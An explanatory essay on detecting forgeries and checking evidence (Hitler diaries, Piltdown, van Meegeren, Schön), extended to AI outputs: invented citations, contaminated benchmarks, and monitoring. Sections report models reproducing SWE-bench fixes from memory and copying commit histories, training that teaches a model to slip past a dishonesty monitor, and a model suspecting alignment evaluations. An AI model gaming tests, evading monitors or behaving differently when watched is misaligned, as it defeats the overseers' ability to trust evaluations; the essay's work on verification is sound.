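Before comparing an item with exemplars, a checker should ask where each exemplar came from and how anyone knows it is genuine. The checker should set aside any exemplar that came from the same source as the disputed item until there is separate evidence that it is genuine. This would have ruled out Stiefel's manuscripts and the Gospel of John fragment that came with the Jesus's Wife papyrus. Goodman's argument about precedent classes leads to the same advice.

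Forgeries among the comparison samples can weaken a handwriting test or even make a match evidence of forgery. If Kujau wrote every comparison sample, his own new pages might match them 95% of the time, and genuine Hitler pages perhaps 40% of the time, because his imitation was good but imperfect. A match would then favour forgery by about 2.4 to 1, but the examiner would report it as evidence that the page was genuine.

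### Copied errors and missing knowledge

A correct fact is weak evidence that a document is authentic if a forger could have looked it up. An error that the document shares with another source is more useful, because two people who independently describe the same event seldom make the same mistake. The checker still has to find out where the error began. A real diarist in 1937 could have copied a wrong date from that morning's newspaper, but not from a book that Domarus published after the war.

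Missing knowledge takes more judgement to interpret, since people leave things out of diaries for many reasons, and one dull entry shows very little. But if a real head of government revealed something unpublished in only 5% of entries, the chance of finding nothing unpublished in 100 entries would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. This calculation assumes that the entries are independent, and it fails if the diarist had decided to leave out all secrets. Henke's answer to the possibility of deliberate omission was that the diarist says in the first volume that he is confiding his ideas to future generations.

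The test for missing knowledge works less well on AI. Kujau relied mainly on a newspaper and one reference book, whereas a language model's training data includes more published history than any checker has read, so gaps in its knowledge of published facts will seldom reveal that a text is false. Unpublished details, such as why a laboratory discarded four samples, are a better test, but the checker needs access to the laboratory's records. A model can also fill a gap by inventing something plausible, and invented references are the easiest to check.

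### Invented citations

In 2023 a judge in New York sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Courts worldwide have since issued more than 2,000 decisions involving AI-fabricated material, according to a database cited in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). More than 800 involve licensed lawyers, and most of the rest involve people representing themselves. *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (Lee, 2026) counts confirmed and suspected UK cases together and, like the database, includes only fabrications that somebody noticed.

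Researchers can estimate how often scientific papers cite works that don't exist by checking every reference in a large archive. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, did this for 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. They looked up each title in two large databases, cleaned up the titles that had no match, and searched Google Scholar for those still missing. Some real references always fail such a search, for instance because software garbled the title. So the researchers measured the failure rate from before language models were widely used and counted only failures above that rate.

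By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN (which covers social science and law) and 0.27% in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. Zhao and colleagues estimated a total of 146,932 for 2025, assuming the trend continued to the end of the year. Most affected papers had only a few such references among many real ones, which suggests that authors accepted references from a model without checking them all.

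A separate audit in *The Lancet*, led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, found far fewer fabricated references, 4,046 in 2,810 PubMed Central articles, according to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references in nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical articles*. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the share of papers affected rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

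The two studies' estimates differ by a factor of dozens. Papers in Zhao and colleagues' PubMed Central sample had about 51 references each, so a rate of 0.27% means roughly one invented reference for every seven papers. The Lancet audit covered only references with a standard identifier, which invented papers may well lack. According to Practical Neurology, the auditors estimated how many of the references they flagged were really fabricated, but not how many fabricated references they missed. Their count is therefore close to a minimum. Zhao and colleagues' estimate should be nearer the full total, but it would be too high if authors had also begun citing more real works that the databases don't cover.

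Both studies show a steep rise, and so do smaller ones. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found invented references in nearly 300 papers from three language-technology conferences held in 2024 and 2025. Half of those papers came from the most recent conference. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports that invented references at one computing education conference rose from 3 to 17 in a year.

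Peer review removes few invented references. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints to journal publication and found that 85.3% of the invented references were still in the published versions. Corrections after publication are also rare. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team flagged remained uncorrected.

### Tools for finding them

Several free programs extract the references from a paper and look them up. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five of them on 104 references that they had checked by hand, 71 of them sound and 33 faulty. Some of the faulty references had wrong titles or mismatched authors, and others were ones that nobody could verify. The last two columns of the table are likelihood ratios calculated from their counts.

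| Tool | Faulty references flagged (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) | How much a flag favours "faulty" | How much a pass favours "sound" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 1.9 | 16 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 2.0 | 8.6 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 2.2 | 5.0 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

A pass from RefChecker was good evidence that a reference was sound, though the figure of 16 depends on a single missed fake. A flag was much weaker evidence that a reference was invented. If 0.39% of references are invented, as on arXiv, 10,000 references would include 39 invented ones. At the rates in the table, RefChecker would flag about 38 of those and some 5,050 sound references, so only about one flag in 134 would be correct. Somebody has to check the flagged references by hand. *Testing Our Foundations* used a cautious manual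 check, which confirmed 30 of 464 candidates.

The databases these tools rely on are also becoming contaminated. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries in Google Scholar that match no real publication but appear in other papers' reference lists. Their method accepts a title if Google Scholar shows several papers citing it, so an invented paper would pass once enough authors had copied the citation. This repeats Stiefel's mistake in a new form, and a checker can avoid it by opening the cited work itself, since an index entry may show only that other people cited it.

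### Real sources that do not support the claim

Looking up a cited case shows that it exists, but only a careful reading shows whether it supports the argument, as Hicks points out. A later court may also have overturned it. Hicks cites research in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside, or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. A lawyer who knew the case being argued would have known about those arguments, so the missing-knowledge test applies here too, but the checker must have read the file to use it.

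*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the citations in research reports that 14 models wrote with web search. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the specific claim in only 39% to 77% of cases. A reader who clicks a link and sees a relevant page has therefore learned little about whether the claim is true.

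Citations got worse when the researchers raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150. The share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

These figures may exaggerate the problem. An AI judge assessed the claims and counted uncertain cases as unsupported. The software also assumed, perhaps wrongly, that a citation at the end of a passage covered every uncited sentence before it. Developers have since released stronger models.

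Errors can also enter between the source and the final report. In many research systems, one AI agent searches, another writes notes, and a third assembles the report from those notes. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) used an AI judge to check what each agent wrote against what it had received. Agents that summarised a single document made mistakes in 0.9% to 14.9% of the sampled sentences, while one that summarised several documents at once made them in 62.0%. These rates are rough, because the judge agreed with human verdicts on only 76% of a sample of 50 sentences.

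The von Epp mistake arose in much the same way. Domarus had printed the telegram correctly, but Kujau got it wrong when he retold it. A checker should therefore compare each claim with the original page instead of the system's notes. The systems also do better with originals. Hirsch and colleagues replaced the notes with extracts from the sources and told the orchestrator not to use uncited information, which raised the share of supported claims by 5%.

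### Faulty answer keys

Developers measure AI models with benchmarks, which are sets of problems with reference answers or automatic tests. Faulty benchmarks can mislead people for years. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes how makers of new benchmarks copy answers, including wrong ones, from older benchmarks.

Expert review missed serious flaws in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems. In each problem, a model must fix a fault in real software, and the fix has to pass tests that the model cannot see. Three experts reviewed every problem before the benchmark's release in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a later audit of 138 problems that its o3 model often failed. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%, or about 82 problems, which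 is 16% of the whole benchmark.

Many of the flawed tests rejected correct work. One required a function called "get_annotation", although the problem description didn't include that name. A programmer who fixed the bug but chose a different name would fail the test.

However, a model that had seen the original fix could pass, and the original fixes are public. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce some of the fixes or problem descriptions from memory. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one case, its visible reasoning included a detail that the hidden tests required and that appeared in the software's later release notes. Those 31 problems account for 6.2 percentage points of the total score, slightly more than the 6-point rise in the best published score over the previous six months (from 74.9% to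 80.9%).

As with the forged handwriting samples, the faulty tests favoured whoever had access to the same source. They also gave OpenAI a way to detect copying, because a model that works out its own fix is unlikely to choose a name that was never mentioned. Wrong reference answers can serve the same purpose. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), a study of how well models identify which meaning of a word a sentence uses, reviewers corrected 211 published answers, which let the researchers check whether models still gave the old, wrong ones. They concluded that the models were mostly showing real competence, but described this as evidence, not proof.

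A checker who audits a model's failures should also audit a sample of its passes. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) sorts apparent failures into real errors by the model, correct answers that the grader did not recognise, and faulty problems or reference solutions. Auditing failures this way can reveal that a score is too low, but it misses wrong answers that passed because the key was wrong too.

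OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement and then audited it too. According to OpenAI, human reviewers identified 249 broken tasks among the 731 public ones, while the best models were passing 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. That left 482 sound tasks, so a model with that score must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Some of those may have had lenient tests. But The Decoder reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the public records of past changes to the software.

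## Testing for traces the maker did not plan

A forger can read the same history books as the checker, but cannot prepare for a measurement that nobody has invented yet. Materials also keep traces of age and handling that a forger may overlook. The Piltdown fossils carried both, yet they passed as genuine for four decades, partly because the first chemical test was used to answer the wrong question.

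### Two theories about Piltdown

In December 1912 Charles Dawson, a solicitor and amateur antiquarian, and Arthur Smith Woodward, keeper of geology at what is now London's Natural History Museum, announced a fossil human ancestor from a gravel pit at Piltdown in Sussex. They had pieces of a human-like skull and part of an ape-like jaw, with two molars worn flat like human molars. In August 1913 the anatomist Arthur Keith ridiculed Smith Woodward's reconstruction of the skull. Less than three weeks later, as De Groote and colleagues recount, a canine turned up that closely resembled the one in Smith Woodward's model. In 1915 Dawson reported another molar and more skull fragments from a second site about 3 km away.

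Specialists disagreed over whether the Piltdown skull and jaw belonged to one creature, or a human skull and a fossil ape's jaw had ended up in the same gravel by chance. *Further Contributions to the Solution of the Piltdown Problem* (Weiner, Le Gros Clark and colleagues, 1955) lists the arguments that made the first explanation persuasive. The pieces had lain within a few yards of each other, had a similar colour and seemed to complement each other. Finds at a second site also convinced some doubters, because the same chance mixture was unlikely to happen twice.

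Both explanations assumed that the pieces were real fossils. Wilfrid Le Gros Clark, an Oxford anatomist, later suggested that hardly anyone had questioned this because experienced palaeontologists had reported finding the jaw and canine during their own excavations, and because the faking was skilful. An early claim that the canine contained secondary dentine, which a tooth lays down in response to long natural wear, was wrong but had also made artificial filing seem unlikely.

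In 1949 Kenneth Oakley, a geologist at the museum, measured the fluorine in the bones. Buried bone absorbs fluorine from groundwater, so among bones from the same gravel the older ones should contain more. In *The Solution of the Piltdown Problem*, Weiner, Oakley and Le Gros Clark (1953) explain that the results ruled out a jaw older than the skull. To anyone who believed both were fossils, this seemed to support the theory that they came from a single creature.

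But with samples of less than 10 milligrams, the 1949 method was inaccurate and could not clearly separate fossil specimens from modern ones. A modern ape's jaw could therefore have given much the same result as a fossil jaw of the skull's age, which means the likelihood ratio was close to one, but nobody was comparing those two possibilities. Oakley had also noticed that the dentine beneath the teeth's dark surface was pure white, like that of recent teeth, but he did not conclude that the teeth were modern.

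### Testing for a modern jaw

Joseph Weiner, another Oxford anatomist, then proposed that someone had altered a modern ape's jaw to look like a fossil. When he filed and stained chimpanzee teeth, they looked remarkably like the Piltdown ones. The jaw was also missing the joint and other parts that would have shown whether it fitted the skull, as one would expect if a forger had broken them off.

Weiner pointed out that nobody had measured the jaw's organic content. Bone slowly loses nitrogen as its protein breaks down, so recent bone should contain more nitrogen than old bone. The museum had a new method for measuring very small amounts, and the Government Laboratory repeated the fluorine test with better techniques and mostly larger samples.

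| Sample | Nitrogen | Fluorine |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh bone | 4.1% | not reported |
| Piltdown jaw | 3.9% | under 0.03% |
| Neolithic bone from Kent | 1.9% | not reported |
| Piltdown skull, first site | 1.4% | 0.1% |
| Upper Pleistocene bone | 0.7% (London) | at least 0.1% (near Piltdown) |

The jaw had almost as much nitrogen as fresh bone, and less than a third as much fluorine as the skull. Buried bone gains fluorine and loses nitrogen through different chemical processes, and both tests indicated that the jaw was modern.

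A curator could have innocently added nitrogen by soaking the specimens in a gelatine preservative. But porous skull bone would have absorbed more gelatine than dense dentine, and the teeth contained 4.2% to 5.1% nitrogen, far more than the skull.

The teeth also showed signs of filing:

- The molars were flatter than natural wear would make them, with sharp edges where chewing would have left bevelled ones.
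- Their flat surfaces did not line up with each other, although neighbouring teeth normally wear down together.
- The canine was so worn that the damage reached the pulp cavity, but X-rays showed that it had only just finished growing in, or had not quite finished.
- Under a microscope, the canine and the molar from the second site had fine scratches like those from an abrasive.

The stains gave further evidence. Iron had coloured the skull fragments right through, but in the jaw it was concentrated near the surface, falling from 7% there to 2–3% in a deeper sample. The canine's black coating, which Dawson and Smith Woodward had described as iron-bearing, was a flexible, paint-like substance.

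Chemists also found chromate in the jaw. Smith Woodward had recorded that Dawson dipped the first skull pieces in potassium dichromate, mistakenly believing that this would harden them. Skull fragments found after Smith Woodward joined the excavation contained no chromate. He was present when the jaw was dug up, and nobody could easily have stained it later without his knowing, so someone had probably stained it before it was dug up.

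A forger in 1912 could hardly have planned for the nitrogen test, but anatomists of the time could probably have seen the scratches and mismatched surfaces if they had suspected filing. Weiner's proposal helped in both cases because the team could work out from it which measurements would separate a modern jaw from a fossil one.

By 1955 the team had extended its tests to everything from the sites. Someone had stained the flint tools, carved the bone implement with a steel knife and planted animal fossils, some of them from abroad. Gavin de Beer, the museum's director, was too optimistic when he wrote that the new methods would make a similar forgery virtually impossible. When Keisch, Feller and colleagues (1967) introduced a new test for paintings, they observed that forgeries tend to improve as forgers learn how examiners work.

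### One orang-utan at two sites

In 2016 De Groote and colleagues tested the remains for DNA. The canine from the first site and the molar from the second carried the same type of Bornean orang-utan mitochondrial DNA, which animals inherit from their mothers. The jaw yielded no DNA, but the shape of the boundary between enamel and dentine in its molars linked them to the molar from the second site. The researchers concluded that all the ape material very probably came from one animal.

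The DNA match alone would be weaker evidence, because related orang-utans can share a type and the sequence was only 127 bases long. Combined with the tooth shapes, though, it shows that the same animal probably supplied the teeth for both finds. This undermines the best argument for Piltdown Man, which was that the second find independently confirmed the first.

Scans also showed gravel packed into bones and teeth from both sites, and similar putty across the collection. De Groote and colleagues inferred that there was a single forger, most likely Dawson. Two people could have shared the putty, but there is other evidence against him. Nobody found anything at the first site when he was absent, and he never revealed exactly where the second one was.

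### Dating white lead

Keisch and colleagues designed their test to tell twentieth-century forgeries from paintings made in the eighteenth century or earlier. It relies on white lead, a pigment artists have used for more than 2,000 years. Lead ore contains a little uranium, which decays through a series of elements that includes radium-226 and, later, lead-210. In the ore, decaying radium replaces the lead-210 as fast as it decays, so the two have the same activity (the number of atoms decaying per minute).

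Smelting removes most of the radium but leaves the lead-210 with the ordinary lead. The excess lead-210 then halves every 22 years, until the lead-210 activity matches that of the remaining radium. Lead-210 activity is therefore much higher than radium activity in new white lead, but about equal to it in white lead several centuries old. In practice chemists measure polonium-210, which forms from lead-210 and is easier to detect.

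The relationship is:

L(t) − R = (L₀ − R) × e^(−λt)

Here L(t) is the lead-210 activity now, R is the radium activity, L₀ is the lead-210 activity when the lead was new, and t is the number of years since then. The decay constant λ is ln 2 ÷ 22, or about 0.0315 per year. Radium decays so slowly that R hardly changes over a few centuries. All activities are in disintegrations per minute per gram of lead.

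Keisch and colleagues illustrate the test with an imaginary painting, A, which is supposedly from the seventeenth century. It has a polonium activity of 2.0 and a radium activity of 0.1. If someone painted it in 1600:

1. The excess in 1967 is 2.0 − 0.1, or 1.9.
2. The 367 years since 1600 are about 16.7 half-lives, over which any excess shrinks by a factor of about 105,000.
3. The original excess must have been 1.9 × 105,000, or about 200,000.

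The highest original activities among Keisch and colleagues' real samples were between 100 and 200, so the painting cannot date from 1600. A date of 1700 would still require an original activity of about 8,600, and the requirement drops to 200 only for a date around 1820. Because most real samples had started far below 200, the researchers thought any date before the mid-nineteenth century highly unlikely.

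The test cannot give an exact date because ores vary greatly in how much uranium they contain, and smelters removed anywhere from about five-sixths to more than 99.9% of the radium. But a forgery and a genuine painting would differ in age by centuries, so this uncertainty hardly matters.

To check the method, the researchers measured white lead of known age. In all 35 twentieth-century samples, polonium activity was higher than radium activity, usually by a factor of more than ten. In the ten samples from the eighteenth century or earlier, the two agreed within the measurement errors or nearly so. Samples from the early nineteenth century were harder to classify. One French portrait from the 1830s had values of 5.3 and 3.9, with errors large enough that the two could have been equal.

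Ten old samples are also too few to show that the test seldom rejects genuine paintings. Even with no errors in ten, the true error rate could be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence). The evidence later became much stronger. *The Mysterious Box* (Keisch, 1970), a booklet for the public, reports that hundreds of samples had followed the expected pattern.

Other materials in the paint can distort the result. When the researchers mixed 10% gypsum, a common ingredient in the ground layer under a painting, into white lead, the measured radium fell to about a quarter of its real value, which could make an old painting look modern. They therefore recommended sampling nearly pure white lead. Keisch puts the amount needed at about 20 milligrams.

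### The test on the *Emmaus*

Keisch writes that the paint on every suspected van Meegeren he tested was at most 30 or 40 years old. *Den falske Vermeer*, a Danish teaching text by Grøn, gives the measurements for the *Supper at Emmaus*, three other van Meegerens and two accepted Vermeers. The last column of the table gives the equation's result for each painting at an assumed age of 300 years, following Grøn's calculation for the *Emmaus*.

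| Painting | Polonium-210 | Radium-226 | Original activity required |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Supper at Emmaus* | 8.5 | 0.8 | 98,000 |
| *The Washing of the Feet* | 12.6 | 0.26 | 157,000 |
| *Woman Reading Music* | 10.3 | 0.3 | 127,000 |
| *Woman Playing the Lute* | 8.2 | 0.17 | 102,000 |
| *The Lacemaker* (accepted Vermeer) | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1,300 |
| *Officer and Laughing Girl* (accepted Vermeer) | 5.2 | 6.0 | below zero |

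Grøn estimated that the *Emmaus* figure would require ore with about 15% uranium. Even the rare lead ores that are rich in uranium contain only a few per cent.

The figures for the two accepted Vermeers look strange because the calculation multiplies any difference between the two measured activities by about 12,700. *The Lacemaker*'s difference of 0.1 is within the usual measurement error, but multiplying it gives 1,300. For old paint, checkers should therefore ignore the calculated original activity and compare the two measured ones, which are close in both Vermeers, as expected.

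Van Meegeren used white lead because Vermeer had used it. A physicist had tested the principle of lead dating on one old and one recent sample in 1928, before van Meegeren painted the *Emmaus*. But no laboratory could yet measure lead-210 and radium separately in a speck of paint, and an attempt around 1940 that measured their combined radiation gave ambiguous results.

Scientists have since found more traces in the same materials. *Unexpected presence of 14C in inorganic pigment for an absolute dating* describes radiocarbon dating of white lead itself, which can distinguish pigment made by the old corrosion process from modern kinds. Smithsonian Magazine reports on a method that detects carbon-14 from mid-twentieth-century nuclear bomb tests, which is much more abundant in materials from after 1963. The materials in a finished painting stay the same while testing methods improve, so museums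 have good reason to retest old acquisitions.

### What passing leaves open

A test is strongest when the maker could not have prepared for it, because a forgery is then likely to fail. A forgery can still pass by luck, or because the tested part is genuine.

Fluorine testing exposed the Piltdown jaw as a fake but probably made the skull look older than it was. In 1953 the skull's fluorine content matched that of local Upper Pleistocene bones, which are more than 10,000 years old, and Weiner and colleagues accepted that it might be of that age. Later radiocarbon tests dated two of the skull fragments to roughly 600 and 1,000 years old. De Groote and colleagues warn that contamination makes those dates unreliable, but they also describe the skulls as possibly medieval.

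A painting by an imitator working in Vermeer's time would also pass the lead test, as Grøn notes, because its white lead would be as old as Vermeer's. Keisch and colleagues illustrate this limit with a second imaginary painting, B, whose polonium and radium activities are nearly equal at 1.5 and 1.4. They calculate odds of better than 100 to 1 against a date after 1900, but only about 3 to 1 against a date after the early nineteenth century. They can call it a seventeenth-century painting only because they assume the one alternative is a twentieth-century forgery.

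*The contribution of material analysis to the identification of forged writing materials*, a paper on manuscripts of unknown origin, states that even after every appropriate test, an analyst can report only that nothing contradicts the assumption that an object is genuine. It adds that material analysis should never be the only reason for accepting an object made of several parts, such as ink on papyrus, as genuine.

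### Tests that developers have not trained for

For AI, the closest equivalent of an unforeseen measurement is a held-out test, which the developer did not know about or did not train or adjust the model to pass. The simplest way to get one is to write new questions after the developer finishes training the model. Keeping questions secret also works, but only if their answers are not available elsewhere. SWE-bench Verified hid its tests from the models, yet several models could reproduce the published fixes from memory.

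A developer can make a test less reliable without training on it, by using it to choose which version of a model to release. Suppose a company makes twenty versions, each of which would answer 70% of all possible questions correctly. It gives them the same 100 questions and releases the version with the highest score. If the scores vary independently by chance, the best score will average about 78%, although no version is better than the others. The released version would still get only about 70% of new questions right. With 1,000 test questions, the best score would average about 73%.

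Training directly against a test can do more damage. Suppose a monitor flags 80% of a model's dishonest answers and 5% of its honest ones. The developer penalises every flagged answer during training, which halves the number of dishonest answers. But the dishonest answers that survive are mostly of kinds that the monitor misses, so it now catches only 20% of them. For 1,000 answers:

| | Before training | After training |
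|---|---|---|
| Dishonest answers | 200 | 100 |
| Dishonest answers flagged | 160 | 20 |
| Dishonest answers missed | 40 | 80 |
| Dishonest share of the answers that pass | 5.0% | 8.6% |

The developer would see flagged dishonesty fall by seven-eighths, but someone relying on the answers that pass would get twice as many dishonest ones as before. These numbers are invented, and training could turn out better. If the monitor still caught 70% of the remaining 100 dishonest answers, it would miss only 30, and both the model and the accepted answers would have improved. The developer cannot tell from the flags alone which happened, and so needs a second test that played no part in the training.

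Developers need to train against some tests to fix known faults, but they can keep others only for measurement. This takes discipline, because repeatedly changing the model after seeing its results on a held-out test adjusts the model to that test.

New questions may also be too similar to the old ones. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, most of the evaluators' new tests were simple, like the ones the model had been trained to pass. Van Meegeren's hard paint would also have resisted a needle he had never seen. X-rays were more useful because they tested something other than hardness. Someone checking AI-written code could also add a different kind of check, such as asking an engineer to explain why the method should work for every input.

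### Models that recognise tests

Unlike white lead, which decays at the same rate whether or not anyone is measuring it, an AI model may behave differently if something in a task suggests that it is being tested. Even a question that is completely new to the model may therefore not show how it behaves in ordinary use.

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, a December 2026 report from the UK AI Security Institute, describes a test the institute ran on a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

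A model can consider that it might be in a test without being sure, and neither shows that it changed its behaviour. But the figure limits what a tester can safely conclude from good results. If a model behaves well in all of 1,000 runs, the tester can be 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than 0.3% of such runs. But if the model suspected a test in 960 of them, only the other 40 show how it acts without that suspicion, and 40 runs can rule out only misbehaviour rates above about 7%. Those 40 may also be unusual, for instance because the task was too short to give the model many clues that it was in a test.

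How much this matters depends on how often the model also suspects a test during real work, and the 96% figure covers only tests. If it suspects a test in 90% of real tasks, its suspicion hardly distinguishes tests from real work (the likelihood ratio is 96/90, or about 1.07), and whatever it does when it suspects a test, it will also do in most of its real work. If it suspects a test in only 5% of real tasks, the ratio is about 19, and good behaviour in tests could be a poor guide to its behaviour in real work.

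Developers could measure the other half on ordinary tasks, with users' permission, and check a random sample of the results. This is slower than a prepared test because nobody has written down the right answers in advance, and the sample may miss rare faults. But real tasks don't look artificial, as a tester's scenario can. The Forensic Science Regulator prefers to test human experts without their knowledge for the same reason.

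### Reading a model's internal activity

A language model computes an answer from its input in many layers, and the intermediate numbers are called its internal activity. Researchers can train a small program, called a probe, on the activity recorded during labelled examples, such as honest and dishonest answers, and then use it to classify new cases. They can also translate the activity into readable text.

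These readings are appealing for a reason similar to lead-210. Training for approval rewards answers that people like, but it doesn't directly reward internal activity that looks honest. A model could therefore give a convincing false answer while its internal activity still differed from the activity behind a true one. That advantage may disappear if a developer trains the model against the reading, as in the monitor example.

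Readings of a model's internals are much harder to interpret than lead-210 measurements. Keisch and colleagues knew from physics what to expect in old paint, and could check this on paintings of known date. Nobody has a comparable theory of what dishonesty looks like inside a model, so researchers depend on labelled examples, which may not resemble the cases they care about. That is probably why the probe Wen and colleagues tested caught planted faults but missed errors that had become persuasive through ordinary training. The 1949 fluorine test failed in a similar way, because Oakley had designed it to separate bones of very different geological ages and it could not identify a modern jaw.

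Anthropic's interpretability team studies how models work internally. In the team's December 2026 *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey writes that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Tools that do this are forming the basis of monitors Anthropic already runs in production, but the team says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

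For now, a suspicious result from the tool is a good reason to investigate an answer, while a clean result adds only a little support for it. To measure that support, a developer would need to know how often the tool gives clean results for false answers of that kind. The developer could estimate this rate from past errors that users or auditors found without the tool, since these are more likely than planted errors to resemble future errors that arise naturally.

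Outside checkers usually cannot take such readings because they receive a model's answers without access to its internal activity. Most specialists who studied Piltdown Man had the same difficulty. The museum kept the original bones locked away and gave them casts, which reproduced the shape of the jaw but contained none of its nitrogen. The museum also had to weigh each new test against the damage drilling would do to a unique specimen. A developer, by contrast, can let a checker examine a copy of a model without harming the original. If the developer keeps old versions and their logs, checkers can re-examine them when better methods are available.

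## Redoing the work

A checker who doubts a reported result can try to reproduce it. This is slower than most other checks, but the person who reported the result cannot pass it just by writing a more convincing report. But the outcome can be unclear. Other laboratories tried for about two years to repeat the physicist Jan Hendrik Schön's experiments, and their failures did not expose him. He was caught after colleagues noticed that two of his graphs looked alike.

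### Schön's transistors

Schön worked at Bell Labs in New Jersey, the research arm of Lucent Technologies. According to Physics World's *Molecular electronics claims called into question* (2002), his group reported in *Nature* on 18 October 2001 that it had made a transistor from a single layer of molecules, and in *Science* on 8 November that it had made one from a single molecule. A transistor is a switch in which the voltage on one electrode, the gate, controls the current between two others. Engineers had been shrinking transistors for decades, and a single molecule was about the smallest size they could hope to reach.

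Physics World's *Bell Labs in the spotlight* counted more than 60 papers by Schön between January 2000 and the middle of 2002. Several claimed that a very strong electric field, applied through a gate, could turn organic crystals into superconductors, which carry current without resistance. In other laboratories, the insulating layer under the gate broke down before the field was strong enough. Schön made his own layers on a machine at the University of Konstanz in Germany, where he had been a doctoral student.

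Physics Today's *Bell Labs Convenes Committee to Investigate Questions of Scientific Misconduct* (2002) reports that no team had managed to reproduce the work on organic crystals and thin films. At Delft University of Technology, Jeong-O Lee and Günther Lientschnig spent six months on the single-layer transistor. They tested more than 1,000 devices, and almost all short-circuited. Lee told Delta, the university's newspaper, that the molecules seemed much too short to work in the usual way, but that people had to take the data seriously because of Bell Labs' reputation.

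Groups at IBM and Delft both failed to reproduce Schön's results. Semiconductor Digest's *Another nail in Schon’s research coffin* dates IBM's publication to 19 December 2002 and Delft's to about three weeks later, months after Bell Labs had fired Schön. A group that started work in early 2002 could not have read about either failure.

*In the Matter of J. Hendrik Schon* (Goodstein, 2002) explains why failed attempts were treated as such weak evidence. Results in this field depended on the skill and luck of whoever prepared the sample, so nobody took a failure as proof of anything. Suppose a competent group would fail 70% of the time if the effect were real, and every time if it were not. One failure would then favour "not real" by only 1.4 to 1 (100% against 70%). Ten independent failures would favour it by about 35 to 1, but the failures would not be independent if all ten groups lacked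 the same thing, such as an insulating layer as good as those from Konstanz.

A single successful repetition would have given physicists much stronger evidence than a failed one. Suppose another group would see the effect 30% of the time if it were real, and 2% of the time by accident if it were not. A success would then be 15 times as likely if the effect were real. So when an experiment is hard to do, a successful repetition is strong evidence for the effect, while a failed one is only weak evidence against it.

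### The same noise in different experiments

In spring 2002 some researchers at Bell Labs told Lydia Sohn, a physicist at Princeton, that figures in the *Nature* and *Science* papers looked very similar, although they were supposed to show two different devices. Every electrical measurement contains small random variations, called noise, which should differ even between two measurements of the same device. In these two graphs the noise at both ends matched in every detail.

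Suppose a graph has 30 wiggles, and a checker records only whether each one goes up or down. Two independent measurements would agree on all 30 about once in a billion times. A full match therefore rules out chance, but not a mix-up of files, which was Schön's explanation. He published a corrected figure. Then Paul McEuen of Cornell found some of the same noise in a third graph, from an earlier paper about a different material. McEuen and Sohn later found two more sets of matching curves. By then the suspicions covered six papers in three journals, and Schön was the only author on all six.

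Bell Labs appointed a committee in late May. In September it published its findings on 24 allegations involving 25 papers and 20 co-authors. *Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct* (Beasley, Datta and colleagues, 2002) concluded that Schön had committed misconduct in 16 of the 24. It found that six others were troubling but not proven, and that the remaining two had no clear connection to a publication.

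The allegations were of three kinds. Physics Today's *Investigation Finds that One Lucent Physicist Engaged in Scientific Misconduct* (2002) gives an example of each:

- **Substituted data.** A graph of superconductivity in a plastic, polythiophene, had one curve that was another curve divided by 3.96, except at a single point.
- **Unrealistic precision.** Schön's results on how much voltage his insulating layers could withstand were so regular that he would have needed about 5,000 measurements to get them. They also followed a bell curve, where physicists expected a different shape.
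- **Results that contradict known physics.** A carbon-60 sample became superconducting over a much narrower range of temperatures than such a thin layer should. Schön admitted that part of the curve came from a formula, and told the committee, "I felt that a smoother curve would look much better."

The committee could not test the claims themselves. Schön had not kept proper laboratory records and had deleted almost all his raw data, reportedly because his old computer was short of memory. He had no working devices left, and the machine in Konstanz no longer made layers of the quality he had reported. But Bell Labs still had early drafts of many papers, and the files contained the numbers plotted in the graphs. The committee found the factor of 3.96 in one of these drafts.

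Schön admitted many of the errors but maintained that he had observed the effects. According to EBSCO, *Science* retracted eight of his papers that October, and Konstanz revoked his doctorate in 2004.

### Why co-authors and referees missed it

Other people supplied Schön's materials, but with minor exceptions he made the devices, measured them and processed the data alone. No colleague witnessed any of the most significant results. Christian Kloc, who grew the crystals, told Physics Today that he sent them to groups around the world and could not watch each group take its measurements.

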